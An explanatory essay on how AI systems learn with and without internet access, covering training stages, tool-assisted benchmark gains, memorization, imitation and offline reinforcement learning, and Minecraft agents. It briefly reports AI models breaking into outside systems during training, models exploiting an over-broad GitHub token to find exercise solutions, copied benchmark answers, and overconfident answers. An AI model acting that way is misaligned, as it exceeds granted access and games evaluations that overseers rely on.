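# What limits an AI system's learning: data, training setup or internet access

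## What does an AI system learn from, and where does the internet come in?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the words so far, it computes how probable each possible next word is. It does this using its weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. Most of today's general-purpose AI systems are built around such a model. Nearly all of these models learned from the internet, but that doesn't settle whether they need a connection to it. One model may have trained on a copy of the web and never connected to the internet since, while another searches the web during every answer. We need to distinguish such cases before we can say whether an AI system could acquire arbitrary skills with no internet connection and no further teaching from people.

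### From crawled pages to a running model

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a model's development from beginning to end. One exception is *Olmo 3* (2025), which was released with the data and checkpoints of every stage. Another is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented six language models. The example here is the largest of the six, which has about 375 billion weights.

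| Stage | What the model receives | Do the weights change? | Is a live connection necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Nothing; there is no model yet | No | Yes, for the program that downloads pages |
| Pre-training | Stored text | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | Stored questions with answers | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for its own attempts | Yes | Only if the task itself uses the live web |
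| Deployment | Users' requests | Normally not | Only for looking things up or acting outside |

Data collection starts with crawlers, programs that download and save public web pages. The K2 Team combined several existing crawls with Wikipedia, patents, legal texts and scientific papers, then removed duplicates and filtered for quality. Commercial developers draw on more kinds of material. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company trained that model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), including crawled pages from about March 2013 to May 2026. It also used private datasets, people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, and work samples it commissioned from experienced professionals. Both developers added synthetic data, which is training data produced by a program or another model. The K2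 Team added roughly 10 trillion tokens of it.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The training program takes a stretch of stored text, has the model assign probabilities to the next token, and compares them with the token that follows. If the model gave that token a probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero for certainty, about 0.7 for a probability of one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty and repeats the process. The largest K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens this way, then on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. All of this text came from files prepared beforehand, so pre-training could run without an internet connection.

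Fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to examples of the behaviour that developers want. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where x is a question, yₜ is the t-th token of the stored answer and π is the probability that the model assigns to that token. People do not have to write the answers. Two other language models generated most of those used in K2's last round of fine-tuning.

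In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces the answers itself, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The K2 Team had its model attempt the same task many times, often 32, and passed each attempt to a verifier, a procedure that scores the attempt without a human. Some verifiers were fixed rules and others were language models acting as judges. Each attempt received an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 8 of 32 attempts pass and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success therefore gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the successful token sequences more probable. When all 32 attempts scored the same, there was no difference to learn from, so the K2 Team discarded the group.

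Developers can collect human judgements before this stage. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model scores each response. Developers build that model from people's earlier preferences between answers, so nobody has to watch the training. Simulated people can also replace real ones. When K2 was trained on customer-service and office tools, another language model played the customer and the tools worked on a snapshot of a database.

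Only one of K2's five areas of reinforcement learning was designed to use the live web. To train the model on research questions, the team gave it a tool for opening pages and a search tool backed by a commercial web search service and a local index of about 26 million Wikipedia passages. By the end, around 84% of the text in a typical attempt came from these tools, but only the tokens the model generated counted toward the weight updates. The model therefore used the web for practice, and the training directly reinforced how it searched and answered.

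In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer let its frontier models reach the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company made this decision for security reasons, after incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that the block will last until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate. The decision is good evidence that a leading developer considers training without internet access workable, though it does not yet show whether the resulting models will be as capable.

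A deployed model's weights are stored as a file. The smallest K2 model takes up 2.2 gigabytes and is suitable for a phone, while the largest takes up 758 gigabytes and needs a server with several processors. Both can run without a network connection. A person who uses a chatbot through a website needs a connection to the company's server, but that connection does not by itself let the model reach anything else. The weights normally stay fixed during use, which limits what a deployed model can learn, although conversations may be stored and used to train a later model.

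### Three things called internet access

The first source is the stored text that a model trained on. What the model learns from this text is stored in its weights, so it remains available without an internet connection. Anthropic (2026) tested this by asking its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up online. The model answered more of them correctly than its predecessor had, but also gave slightly more wrong answers. Stored text also has an end date, which Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists as January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7 and August 2025 for Opus 4.6.

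Live lookup means fetching a page or search result while the system is running. It requires an internet connection and software that carries out the model's requests, and a user or developer can turn it off without altering the model.

A channel for acting on outside systems goes further than lookup, because it lets a system send messages, fill in forms, place orders or run commands on somebody else's computer. The two overlap, since every request for a page also sends something out, and the recipient may react to it. "Live access" is a convenient name for lookup and action together. A model can have the stored text without either, as a downloaded model does on a laptop in flight mode.

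### Two meanings of "offline"

In everyday speech, a computer is offline when it has no network connection. In machine learning, the word also has a second meaning, unrelated to networks. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use it for methods that learn from data collected earlier and gather no more. An "online" learner acts in an environment and learns from what happens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends offline learning where trying things out would be expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. However, as Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, an offline learner has no data on what would have followed from actions that nobody took, and it cannot take them to find out.

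Specialists have trouble with the vocabulary too. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that "off-policy", "batch" and "offline" can all describe learning from data collected beforehand, and gives "offline" a single meaning to avoid confusion. The risk of confusion is greater in a discussion of internet access, where "offline" can also mean disconnected from the internet. A chess program that learns by playing against itself on a computer with no internet connection is offline in this everyday sense, but its learning is technically online because it generates new data as it plays. A program that learns drug dosing from old hospital records is learning offline in the technical sense, even if its server is connected to the internet.

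Being disconnected is different from learning from recordings. A system is disconnected if it has no live internet access. It is learning from recordings if it has a fixed dataset and no chance to try anything out. Pre-training is learning from recordings, but reinforcement learning on stored mathematics problems is not, even when the system is disconnected, because each attempt is new and receives its own score.

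### Learning, in-context learning and lookup

A model can pick up a task from its input, which is called in-context learning. If someone invents a card game and types the rules into a chat window, for example, the model may play it tolerably well. But its weights don't change, so it needs the rules again in a new conversation. Learning in the strict sense changes the weights and outlasts the conversation. The biggest K2 model accepts about 512,000 tokens of input at once, equivalent to several long books, compared with the 15.1 trillion tokens used in its pre-training.

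Looking something up is a third process, but it relies on the second, because a retrieved page helps only when it is in the input and the model uses it. A system may also write notes to a file and read them later. Its behaviour then improves over time while its weights stay fixed, but the improvement is lost if the file is deleted.

Someone who sees only a system's answers can easily mistake lookup for learning. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper on learning from recordings, prevents this by barring the trained system from its own dataset at test time. The K2 Team encountered the problem by accident. It had given the isolated workspaces where its models practised an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. At first the token also gave access to the team's private repositories, where the models found solutions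 to their exercises. A score earned that way measures access to the solutions and would fall once the token expired.

### What can be missing

If a system without internet access lacks a skill, the missing connection may or may not be the reason. It helps to check whether the system lacks the information, feedback or computation needed for that skill, or a procedure that uses them.

Information means the facts that the skill depends on, which somebody else can collect ahead of time. Feedback means a response to the learner's own attempts. It is also a kind of information, but nobody can fully record it in advance because it depends on what the learner does. The discarded groups in K2's training are a small example of missing feedback. When a pass-or-fail task is so hard that every attempt fails, all the attempts get the same score, regardless of how close they came.

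Computation is missing when the answer follows from what the system already has but nobody has worked it out. The K2 Team attached questions to its web documents, such as how many times the letter "g" occurs, and used a simple program to calculate the answers. The team notes that this adds no information to the document and only spells out the computation. Finally, a procedure can fail even when the other three are present. When the team applied its reinforcement learning recipe for mathematics to a late version of its smallest model, the model's answers lost their variety and its performance fell. Alternating mathematics with programming exercises let the mathematics results improve again.

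An AI system needs little outside information to learn chess. The rules fit on a few pages and determine every legal move and every result, so a stored text supplies the information and the rules also serve as the verifier. The system still needs computation, since the game branches far too quickly for anyone to calculate it to the end, and a procedure that turns played games into better play, such as self-play, in which the system is its own opponent. Internet access would add other people's games, which might save time.

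Controlling a robot hand is harder to learn from a library. The controller has to turn camera images and joint readings into motor commands many times a second, and no manual lists how far a particular fingertip slips on a particular cube. Videos from the web show other hands and don't record the forces involved. Recordings of the hand's own movements help, and so does a simulator, to the extent that its physics is accurate. The remaining feedback has to come from using the hand itself. A robot with no internet connection can still get this feedback by trying again each time it drops the cube, as often as its motors allow.

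A model that can't give yesterday's share price lacks only information. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the European Union on 3 September 2026, and according to the company's own summary, the latest training data dated from 6 August. The weights therefore could not contain the closing price of 2 September. Reasoning could not have recovered it with certainty either, because two worlds with identical records up to 6 August can have different prices four weeks later. Practice with scored guesses might improve the model's forecasts, but it could not make them certain. The model needs only the price itself, and a person who reads it in a newspaper and types it in can supply it as well as a web search can.

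## How much does live internet access add to a trained model?

Researchers can measure what live access adds by giving a model the same questions twice, first with only its weights (the closed-book condition) and then with a search tool. The difference in scores depends heavily on the questions, ranging from close to zero on some tests to almost 50 percentage points on others.

### The same models with and without tools

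BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions on dozens of subjects, designed to be difficult for specialists and hard to answer with a quick search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on both, first without tools and then with a search engine, a page reader and a program for running Python code. A model got credit for a question if any of its four attempts was right.

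Other results come from developers. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's figures for the 0813 version of its V4 Pro model, and online notes titled *Humanity's Last Exam* give Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It adds results on ArXivMath, a test of research mathematics, and Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts. rivus' *GPQA Diamond* (2026) compares models on 100 PhD-level science questions.

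| Test | Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 73.0 | Search, page reader, code | *LiveBrowseComp* |
| BrowseComp | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.4 | 69.8 | Search, page reader, code | *LiveBrowseComp* |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Seed 2.0 | 50.2 | 58.2 | Search, page reader, code | *LiveBrowseComp* |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | Search, page reader, code | *Humanity’s Last Exam* |
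| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | Not specified | LLM Reference |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3 Pro | 93 | 90 | Search | rivus |
| ArXivMath | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3 | 93.9 | Not specified | Anthropic |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6 | 86.2 | Image cropper, code; no search | Anthropic |

Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the testers allowed different numbers of attempts and used different software. Search helped most on BrowseComp, as expected for a browsing test, though MiniMax M2.5 surprisingly answered 44.5% of the questions from memory. On Humanity's Last Exam, where more of the difficulty lies in the reasoning, tools added between 6 and 17 points. The drop on GPQA Diamond was only three questions in a hundred, which is weak evidence that search does harm and no evidence that it helps.

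The best available comparison for simple factual recall is older and comes from Tavily, which has an interest in the result because it sells search to AI developers. Tavily reports that GPT-4.1, working from search results, correctly answered 93.3% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It reports an improvement of about 51.7%. If that means percentage points, the model alone scored about 42%; if it means a relative gain, the model alone scored about 62%. Either way, search supplied many facts that the model could not recall.

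### What these comparisons mix together

Since "tools" often include code, part of a gain may come from calculation rather than internet access. On Chartography, for example, Fable 5.1's score doubled when it could crop the image and run programs on it, neither of which requires a connection. Code probably helps less with BrowseComp's questions about obscure people and events, but the published scores don't separate the effect of code from that of internet access.

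A search can also turn up a test's answers, because people discuss well-known benchmarks online. Anthropic blocked websites that discuss Humanity's Last Exam, had another model read every transcript for signs of a copied answer, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. When Anthropic (2026) improved this check for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it found three more cases and lowered that model's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Closed-book scores have a similar weakness, since the training text may contain a benchmark's answers. In *SimpleQA Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI says it suspects this of one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

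A useless search tool can also be worse than none. *LiveBrowseComp* gave six models a stored library of web documents, with everything that supported the correct answers removed. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. The library still contained documents that looked relevant, and the models tended to pursue these instead of relying on what they had learned in training. A broken connection that returns only error messages might do less harm, but the result is a reason to remove the search tool when disconnecting a system that normally relies on it.

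A model can also search without live internet access. *BrowseComp-Plus*, the benchmark that library came from, replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents, which could be stored on an offline computer. GPT-5 scored 55.9% on it with one retrieval program and 70.1% with a better one. However, the collection's developers knew the questions and included documents that answer them, which someone building a library for unknown future questions could not do.

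### How much the weights can hold

A model stores facts in its weights rather than in a list. To store the capital of Australia, for example, training adjusts many weights until the model gives "Canberra" a high probability after "The capital of Australia is". In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information weights can hold in this way. They trained small language models on random sequences of tokens, which have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorising them.

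The researchers drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits of information and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. After training, they calculated how many bits it would still take to reconstruct the data with the model's help. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is the same penalty as in pre-training but measured in bits. They counted the reduction from the original number of bits as memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, the memorised total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

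At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with one trillion weights could hold 450 gigabytes. An earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which Morris and colleagues cite, would make it 250 gigabytes. The higher figure is a long extrapolation, because it comes from models with at most 20 million weights, 50,000 times fewer than a trillion.

The training text is far larger than the model's estimated capacity. At roughly four bytes per token, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about what the largest K2 model used in pre-training, takes up some 60,000 gigabytes. The trillion-weight model could memorise less than 1% of that word for word. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at only about 7,000 gigabytes, but even this is more than fifteen times the estimated capacity. Text is repetitive, so its information content is smaller than its size on disk, but facts have to share the weights with grammar,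 reasoning and everything else the model learns.

Rare facts are lost first because they contribute little to the total penalty that training minimises. Suppose that learning a grammatical pattern lowers the penalty by 0.01 on each of a billion tokens, or 10 million in total. Learning the birthplace of a minor poet who appears once might lower it by 5. When there isn't room for both, training favours the pattern. In experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues found that once a model's capacity was full, it memorised less about individual passages and began to learn patterns that carried over to new text.

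A model is more likely to retain a fact that its training text repeats. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduced more of their training text word for word when the models were larger and when passages were duplicated more often. A fact stated in different words on thousands of pages is not quite the same as a duplicated passage, but it also gives training many chances to reinforce the same answer. Developers can also deliberately keep a subject out of the model's weights by filtering the training text.

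What a model can recall depends on more than its capacity. MiniMax M2.5 has 230 billion weights and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, which gives them capacities of about 100 and 720 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per weight. Yet the smaller model answered more than twice as many BrowseComp questions from memory. The difference may come from the choice of training text, leaked test answers, or both.

### What goes out of date

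A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. Anthropic gives June 2026 for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July. Each model was therefore about two months out of date at release, and the gap grows for as long as people use it. Researchers deliberately make this gap much larger in vintage models, which they train only on text written before a chosen historical date.

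*LiveBrowseComp* measured the effect of internet access with 335 new questions that each depend on a fact published within the previous 90 days. The questions cover news, films, video games, sports results, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. Every model scored below 2% without tools, while eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% with them. The scores without tools count the best of four attempts and the scores with tools are averages over four, so scoring both the same way would not narrow the gap.

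The same eleven models had scored between 51% and 77% on BrowseComp with the same tools. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. The paper attributes the models' lower scores on the new questions to missing background knowledge. In a related experiment, more than half of the models' search queries came from the models' own guesses rather than from anything they had retrieved. A model with live access therefore still depends on stored knowledge to decide what to look for.

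These questions exaggerate the loss for ordinary news, because the researchers left out widely reported events and kept only questions that took a person more than half an hour. Braintrust (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, tested four models on 1,329 questions about current events. Without search, the models scored between 2.8% and 50.7%. With search, all four scored between 79% and 85%. The wide range without search may reflect different training cutoffs and differences in how readily each model guesses.

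Recent software news causes the same difficulty. A model's weights don't contain the fact that a developer renamed a function last month, or that a program has a newly discovered security flaw. The model will tend to write the old function name, and the code will fail. If the new manual is on the offline computer, the model can read it and use the right name through in-context learning.

Arithmetic does not go out of date, and grammar changes too slowly to matter over the life of a model. Programming in an established language is also fairly stable. In ProgramBench, a model without internet access receives a finished program and its documentation, and must write code that behaves the same way. On the 166 tasks that Anthropic counted, which include the database program SQLite, Fable 5.1's versions passed 87.6% of the hidden tests. The original programs are open source, so the model may have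 seen much of their code in training. The result is therefore weaker evidence of invention, but still good evidence that the weights can supply what such work requires.

A new question doesn't always require new information. The International Mathematical Olympiad took place on 15 and 16 July 2026, after Opus 5's cutoff. Working without tools, the model wrote four solutions to each of the six problems, and a panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. Anthropic also had human experts grade one solution per problem, and all six received full marks. The model didn't need recent information because the problems were self-contained and relied on old mathematics.

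### Which tasks depend on a connection

People already use disconnected models for everyday work. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can draft a letter, translate a document or explain code. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are open-weight models, so their closed-book scores are a reasonable guide to how well they would answer questions without a connection. People working offline also lose an easy way to check the answers. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

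Live access matters most for tasks whose answers appear or change after the training cutoff, such as reporting today's news, quoting a price or checking whether a program has a newly discovered flaw. Someone can supply this information by hand, but has to keep updating it. Live access matters less for rare older facts, which a stored library can supply if it contains the right documents. Booking a flight or sending a message requires a connection to the outside system, regardless of what the model has learned. For most mathematics, writing and programming, live access adds convenience and some accuracy, but the model still has the skill without it.

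These comparisons measure performance rather than learning, because looking something up doesn't change a model's weights. Training on stored documents does change them. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a model write questions from a collection of 20,000 documents and then practise answering them without seeing the documents. The average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 35.8% to 44.9% on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. It had no documents to consult during those tests either, so the improvement was in its weights.

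## Can a system learn a skill from recordings alone?

The SPICE experiment showed that a model can learn to answer questions better from stored documents. Skills such as driving or playing a video game are harder to learn from recordings, because each action changes the situation the learner faces next. Recordings can still be enough if they contain the situations and actions the skill requires. A learner can imitate what people did, or use the recorded results to work out better actions.

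### Imitation and its errors

An imitation learner receives pairs of states (situations an expert faced) and the actions the expert took in them. Training makes the expert's action more probable in that state, just as pre-training makes the next token more probable. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state.

A policy trained only on recordings of an expert learns only from states that the expert visited. A careful driver's recordings rarely show a car drifting onto the kerb, so a program that drifts there has few examples to follow and will probably make another mistake. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give a limit, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier, on how much worse the policy can perform than the expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between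 0 and 1, and the policy errs with average probability ε in the states that the expert visits. The policy's total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100. But the loss over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual loss depends on when the policy makes its mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at every step and never recovers, it loses about 37 steps on average. If it makes errors only on the first step, an average error rate of 1% over 100 steps means it always gets that step wrong, and it can lose all 100.

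The limit is lower if the learner can act and an expert can correct it. In DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, the learner runs its current policy and the expert gives the right action for each state the policy reached. The learner then trains again on all the data collected, and the process repeats. The extra cost is now at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 1, the limit is 0.01 × 100 = 1 instead of 100. This comparison slightly favors DAgger, because its ε refers to the states that the policy itself reaches, where 1% is harder to achieve.

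The advantage also depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. If a single wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the limit returns to 100. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, being able to question the expert is no better than plain imitation.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still calls DAgger a standard method for reducing these compounding errors. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that experiments favouring such methods usually don't separate the benefit of interaction from the effect of the penalty that training minimises. The εT² limit is therefore better treated as a warning than as a prediction. Corrections don't have to come from the internet or a person. Ross and colleagues got them from a human expert for a racing game and from a planning program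 for Super Mario Bros.

### Joining recordings into a better route

Offline reinforcement learning also uses the results of the recorded actions. Levine and colleagues describe its data as a fixed set of transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Suppose a hospital has two recordings of a delivery robot, and the reward is minus the number of minutes the robot took.

| Recording | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
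|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot | Drive to the hall | −2 | Hall |
| 1 | Hall | Take the ramp | −8 | Clinic |
| 2 | Car park | Drive to the hall | −5 | Hall |
| 2 | Hall | Take the lift | −3 | Clinic |

The learner estimates a value Q(s, a), the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Without the usual discount on later rewards, the rule is Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In the hall, taking the lift has a value of −3 and taking the ramp −8, so the maximum is −3. Driving from the depot to the hall has a reward of −2, so its value is −2 + (−3) = −5.

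The learner has found a five-minute route from the depot to the clinic that neither recording shows. The recorded journeys took ten and eight minutes. A policy that imitated the recordings would take the ramp half the time and average 7.5 minutes. In a similar example from Levine and colleagues, a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers could learn from these to cook one with onions and carrots.

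### Why untried actions look too good

A real task has too many states to list their values in a table, so a neural network estimates them. The network estimates a value for every action, including actions that never appear in the data, and some of these estimates are too high. Because the rule takes the maximum, it selects these overestimates.

Suppose the hall has ten unmarked doors that no recording uses. Each leads to an eight-minute detour, so its true value is −8, but the network's estimate is equally likely to be 6 too high or 6 too low. The chance that all ten estimates are too low is 1 in 1,024, so at least one door almost certainly appears to be worth −2, which is better than the lift's −3. This raises the depot's estimated value from −5 to −4, and the error spreads to every state from which the robot can reach the depot.

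A learner with live practice would go through the door, record the detour and lower its estimate, but one limited to recordings can't. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) notes that the usual stabilising techniques, or more data, reduce the overestimation only slightly.

Pessimistic methods avoid actions that the data do not support. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes several versions. Some keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, some estimate a lower bound on each value, and others train several models and penalise actions on which they disagree. In the hospital, if many recordings support the lift's estimate, a learner using lower bounds might subtract 1 from it and 20 from the estimate for each door. The lift then scores −4 and the best door −22, so the robot takes the lift, even if one of the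 doors opens straight into the clinic.

A pessimistic method can train an agent to be more skilled than whoever made the recordings. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) reports that one such method can train an agent to run moderately well using only recordings of a policy that acted at random. Recordings can also train language models for long tasks. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent with 8 billion weights, trained on 33,000 stored attempts and 21,000 pairs of better and worse ones. Across six benchmarks, it matched or outperformed systems trained with online reinforcement learning. Its developers produced the data for this purpose, so the result is weaker evidence about recordings made for other purposes.

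### Coverage

Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the situations and actions that a skill requires. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines it for a target policy as C, the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a) across all states s and actions a. Here d(s, a) is the share of the target policy's steps that consist of taking action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the same share in the data.

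The five-minute route has two steps, and each makes up half of the target policy's behaviour. Each is also one of the four recorded transitions, or a quarter of the data, so the ratio C is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. If only 1% of the data showed the lift, C would be 50. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the amount of data that is enough for learning grows in proportion to C, so the learner might need 25 times as many recordings. C is 1 when the recordings come from the target policy itself. It can also be small when the data leave out most of the building, because it depends only on how well they cover the places on the target route.

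If the target policy uses a door that no recording shows, the calculation divides by zero and C is infinite. Two hospitals could have identical recordings even if the door leads straight to the clinic in one and is locked in the other. No method can tell from these recordings which hospital the robot is in.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that when the ratio for the best policy is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the recorded behaviour. This is true in the worst case, but a learner can often do better. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well. The robot could still combine the depot and lift recordings, even if the door were faster. It might also guess correctly about the door from other doors it has seen, although the theory wouldn't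 guarantee this.

Nobody can calculate the ratio for the best policy exactly from the data, because that policy is unknown. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes coverage in this setting as "inherited, not constructed". For a system trained on a copy of the internet, coverage depends on what people happened to write down or film.

### Learning Minecraft without playing it

In Minecraft, players collect materials and build tools in a world of blocks that the game generates anew each time. To get a diamond, a player must make a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one, then one from iron smelted in a furnace, and then dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

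*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. The recordings cover 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors and include video, the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of events such as mining a block or crafting a tool.

The researchers began by training a world model, a network that predicts what the player will see next from recent frames and actions. It compresses each frame into a set of numbers and learns to recover these numbers from a noisy version. They then used the recordings to train a policy that imitates players on 20 small tasks, such as mining iron ore, and a reward model that predicts whether a task has succeeded.

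In the last stage, the policy practised in imagined sequences, each starting from a recorded moment. The policy chose an action, the world model predicted the next frame, and the process repeated. The reward model scored the sequence, and training made actions that did better than expected more probable and the others less probable. A penalty kept the policy close to its imitation of the players. This has much the same effect as pessimism, since it favours behaviour for which the world model had examples.

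Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games. They compared Dreamer 4 with agents that only imitated players, including OpenAI's earlier VPT agent and one built on Gemma 3, a model already trained on text and images.

| Agent | Main training material | Stone pickaxe (%) | Iron pickaxe (%) | Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 270,000 hours of web video with inferred actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
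| Imitation from scratch | Contractor recordings | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from Gemma 3 | Contractor recordings, after general pre-training | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from the world model | Contractor recordings | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | Contractor recordings and imagined practice | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Imagined practice had little effect on Dreamer 4's success rate at obtaining a stone pickaxe, but raised its rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only seven games, while its imitation-only version found none. If practice had made no difference, the chance that all seven successes would be Dreamer 4's is about 1 in 128.

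The researchers also gave the agent a fixed list of tasks to follow, starting with ten logs and ending with diamonds. Imitation from scratch produced a stone pickaxe in 53.8% of games with task prompts, but only 8.8% without them. VPT had no prompts either, which partly explains its poor results. Dreamer 4 therefore learned the individual steps from recordings, but not how to put them in order.

Errors in the world model limited what practice could teach. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But it could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that it is far from a full copy of the game.

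Few of the recordings need to include the players' actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model's predictions improved 85% or 100% as much as they did with all the actions, depending on the measure of image quality. This matters for learning from the internet, where video is plentiful but rarely comes with a record of what the player pressed.

Agents that play during training have done better. Dreamer 3, an earlier version of Dreamer 4, needed about 1,400 hours of live play and no human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every Dreamer 3 agent trained on Minecraft discovered diamonds. But Dreamer 3 had simplified crafting controls, while Dreamer 4 had to use the game's own menus. VPT learned to make diamond pickaxes, but only after another 194,000 hours of live practice.

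Later work has raised the success rate of learning from recordings. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced Mirror, in which a video model generates frames showing what a good player would do next and a smaller model works out which actions would produce those frames. Trained on about 3,000 hours of recorded play without interacting with the game, Mirror obtained diamonds in 5.5% of 128 games, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. The two-model design may not account for all of the improvement, because the video model had 14 billion weights, compared with Dreamer 4's 2 billion, and had already trained on internet video. Mirror also relied on hand-written rules for choosing the next subgoal.

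Ryu and colleagues also trained a version that learned its actions by playing, without recorded actions or rewards. After about 140 hours of play, it made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of games but found no diamonds. Like imitation, it was limited by what the recordings covered. Ryu and colleagues explain that its mistakes led it into situations human players rarely encounter, and that the recordings contained only a few hours of play for each later stage.

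AI can do better in Minecraft than these rates suggest. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that language-model agents finished the game by writing programs to control their players, 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program. In *EviCraft* (2026), agents based on smaller language models found diamonds in 32% to 40% of games when they had to rely on what they could perceive, and a stronger model reached 72%. Language models have already learned about the game from text and can revise their plans as they play, so these results don't measure how well a system can learn mouse and keyboard control from recordings.

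### Can passive data teach cause and effect?

A system may be unable to tell a cause from a correlation using recordings alone, even if it has a very large set of them. Suppose hospital records show that 30 of 100 patients who received a drug died, compared with 10 of 100 patients who didn't receive it. The drug may have killed 20 people. Or doctors may have given it to the sickest patients, 40 of whom would have died without it, so that it saved 10. If the records leave out how ill the patients were, they look the same in both cases, and adding more records of the same kind won't show which is true.

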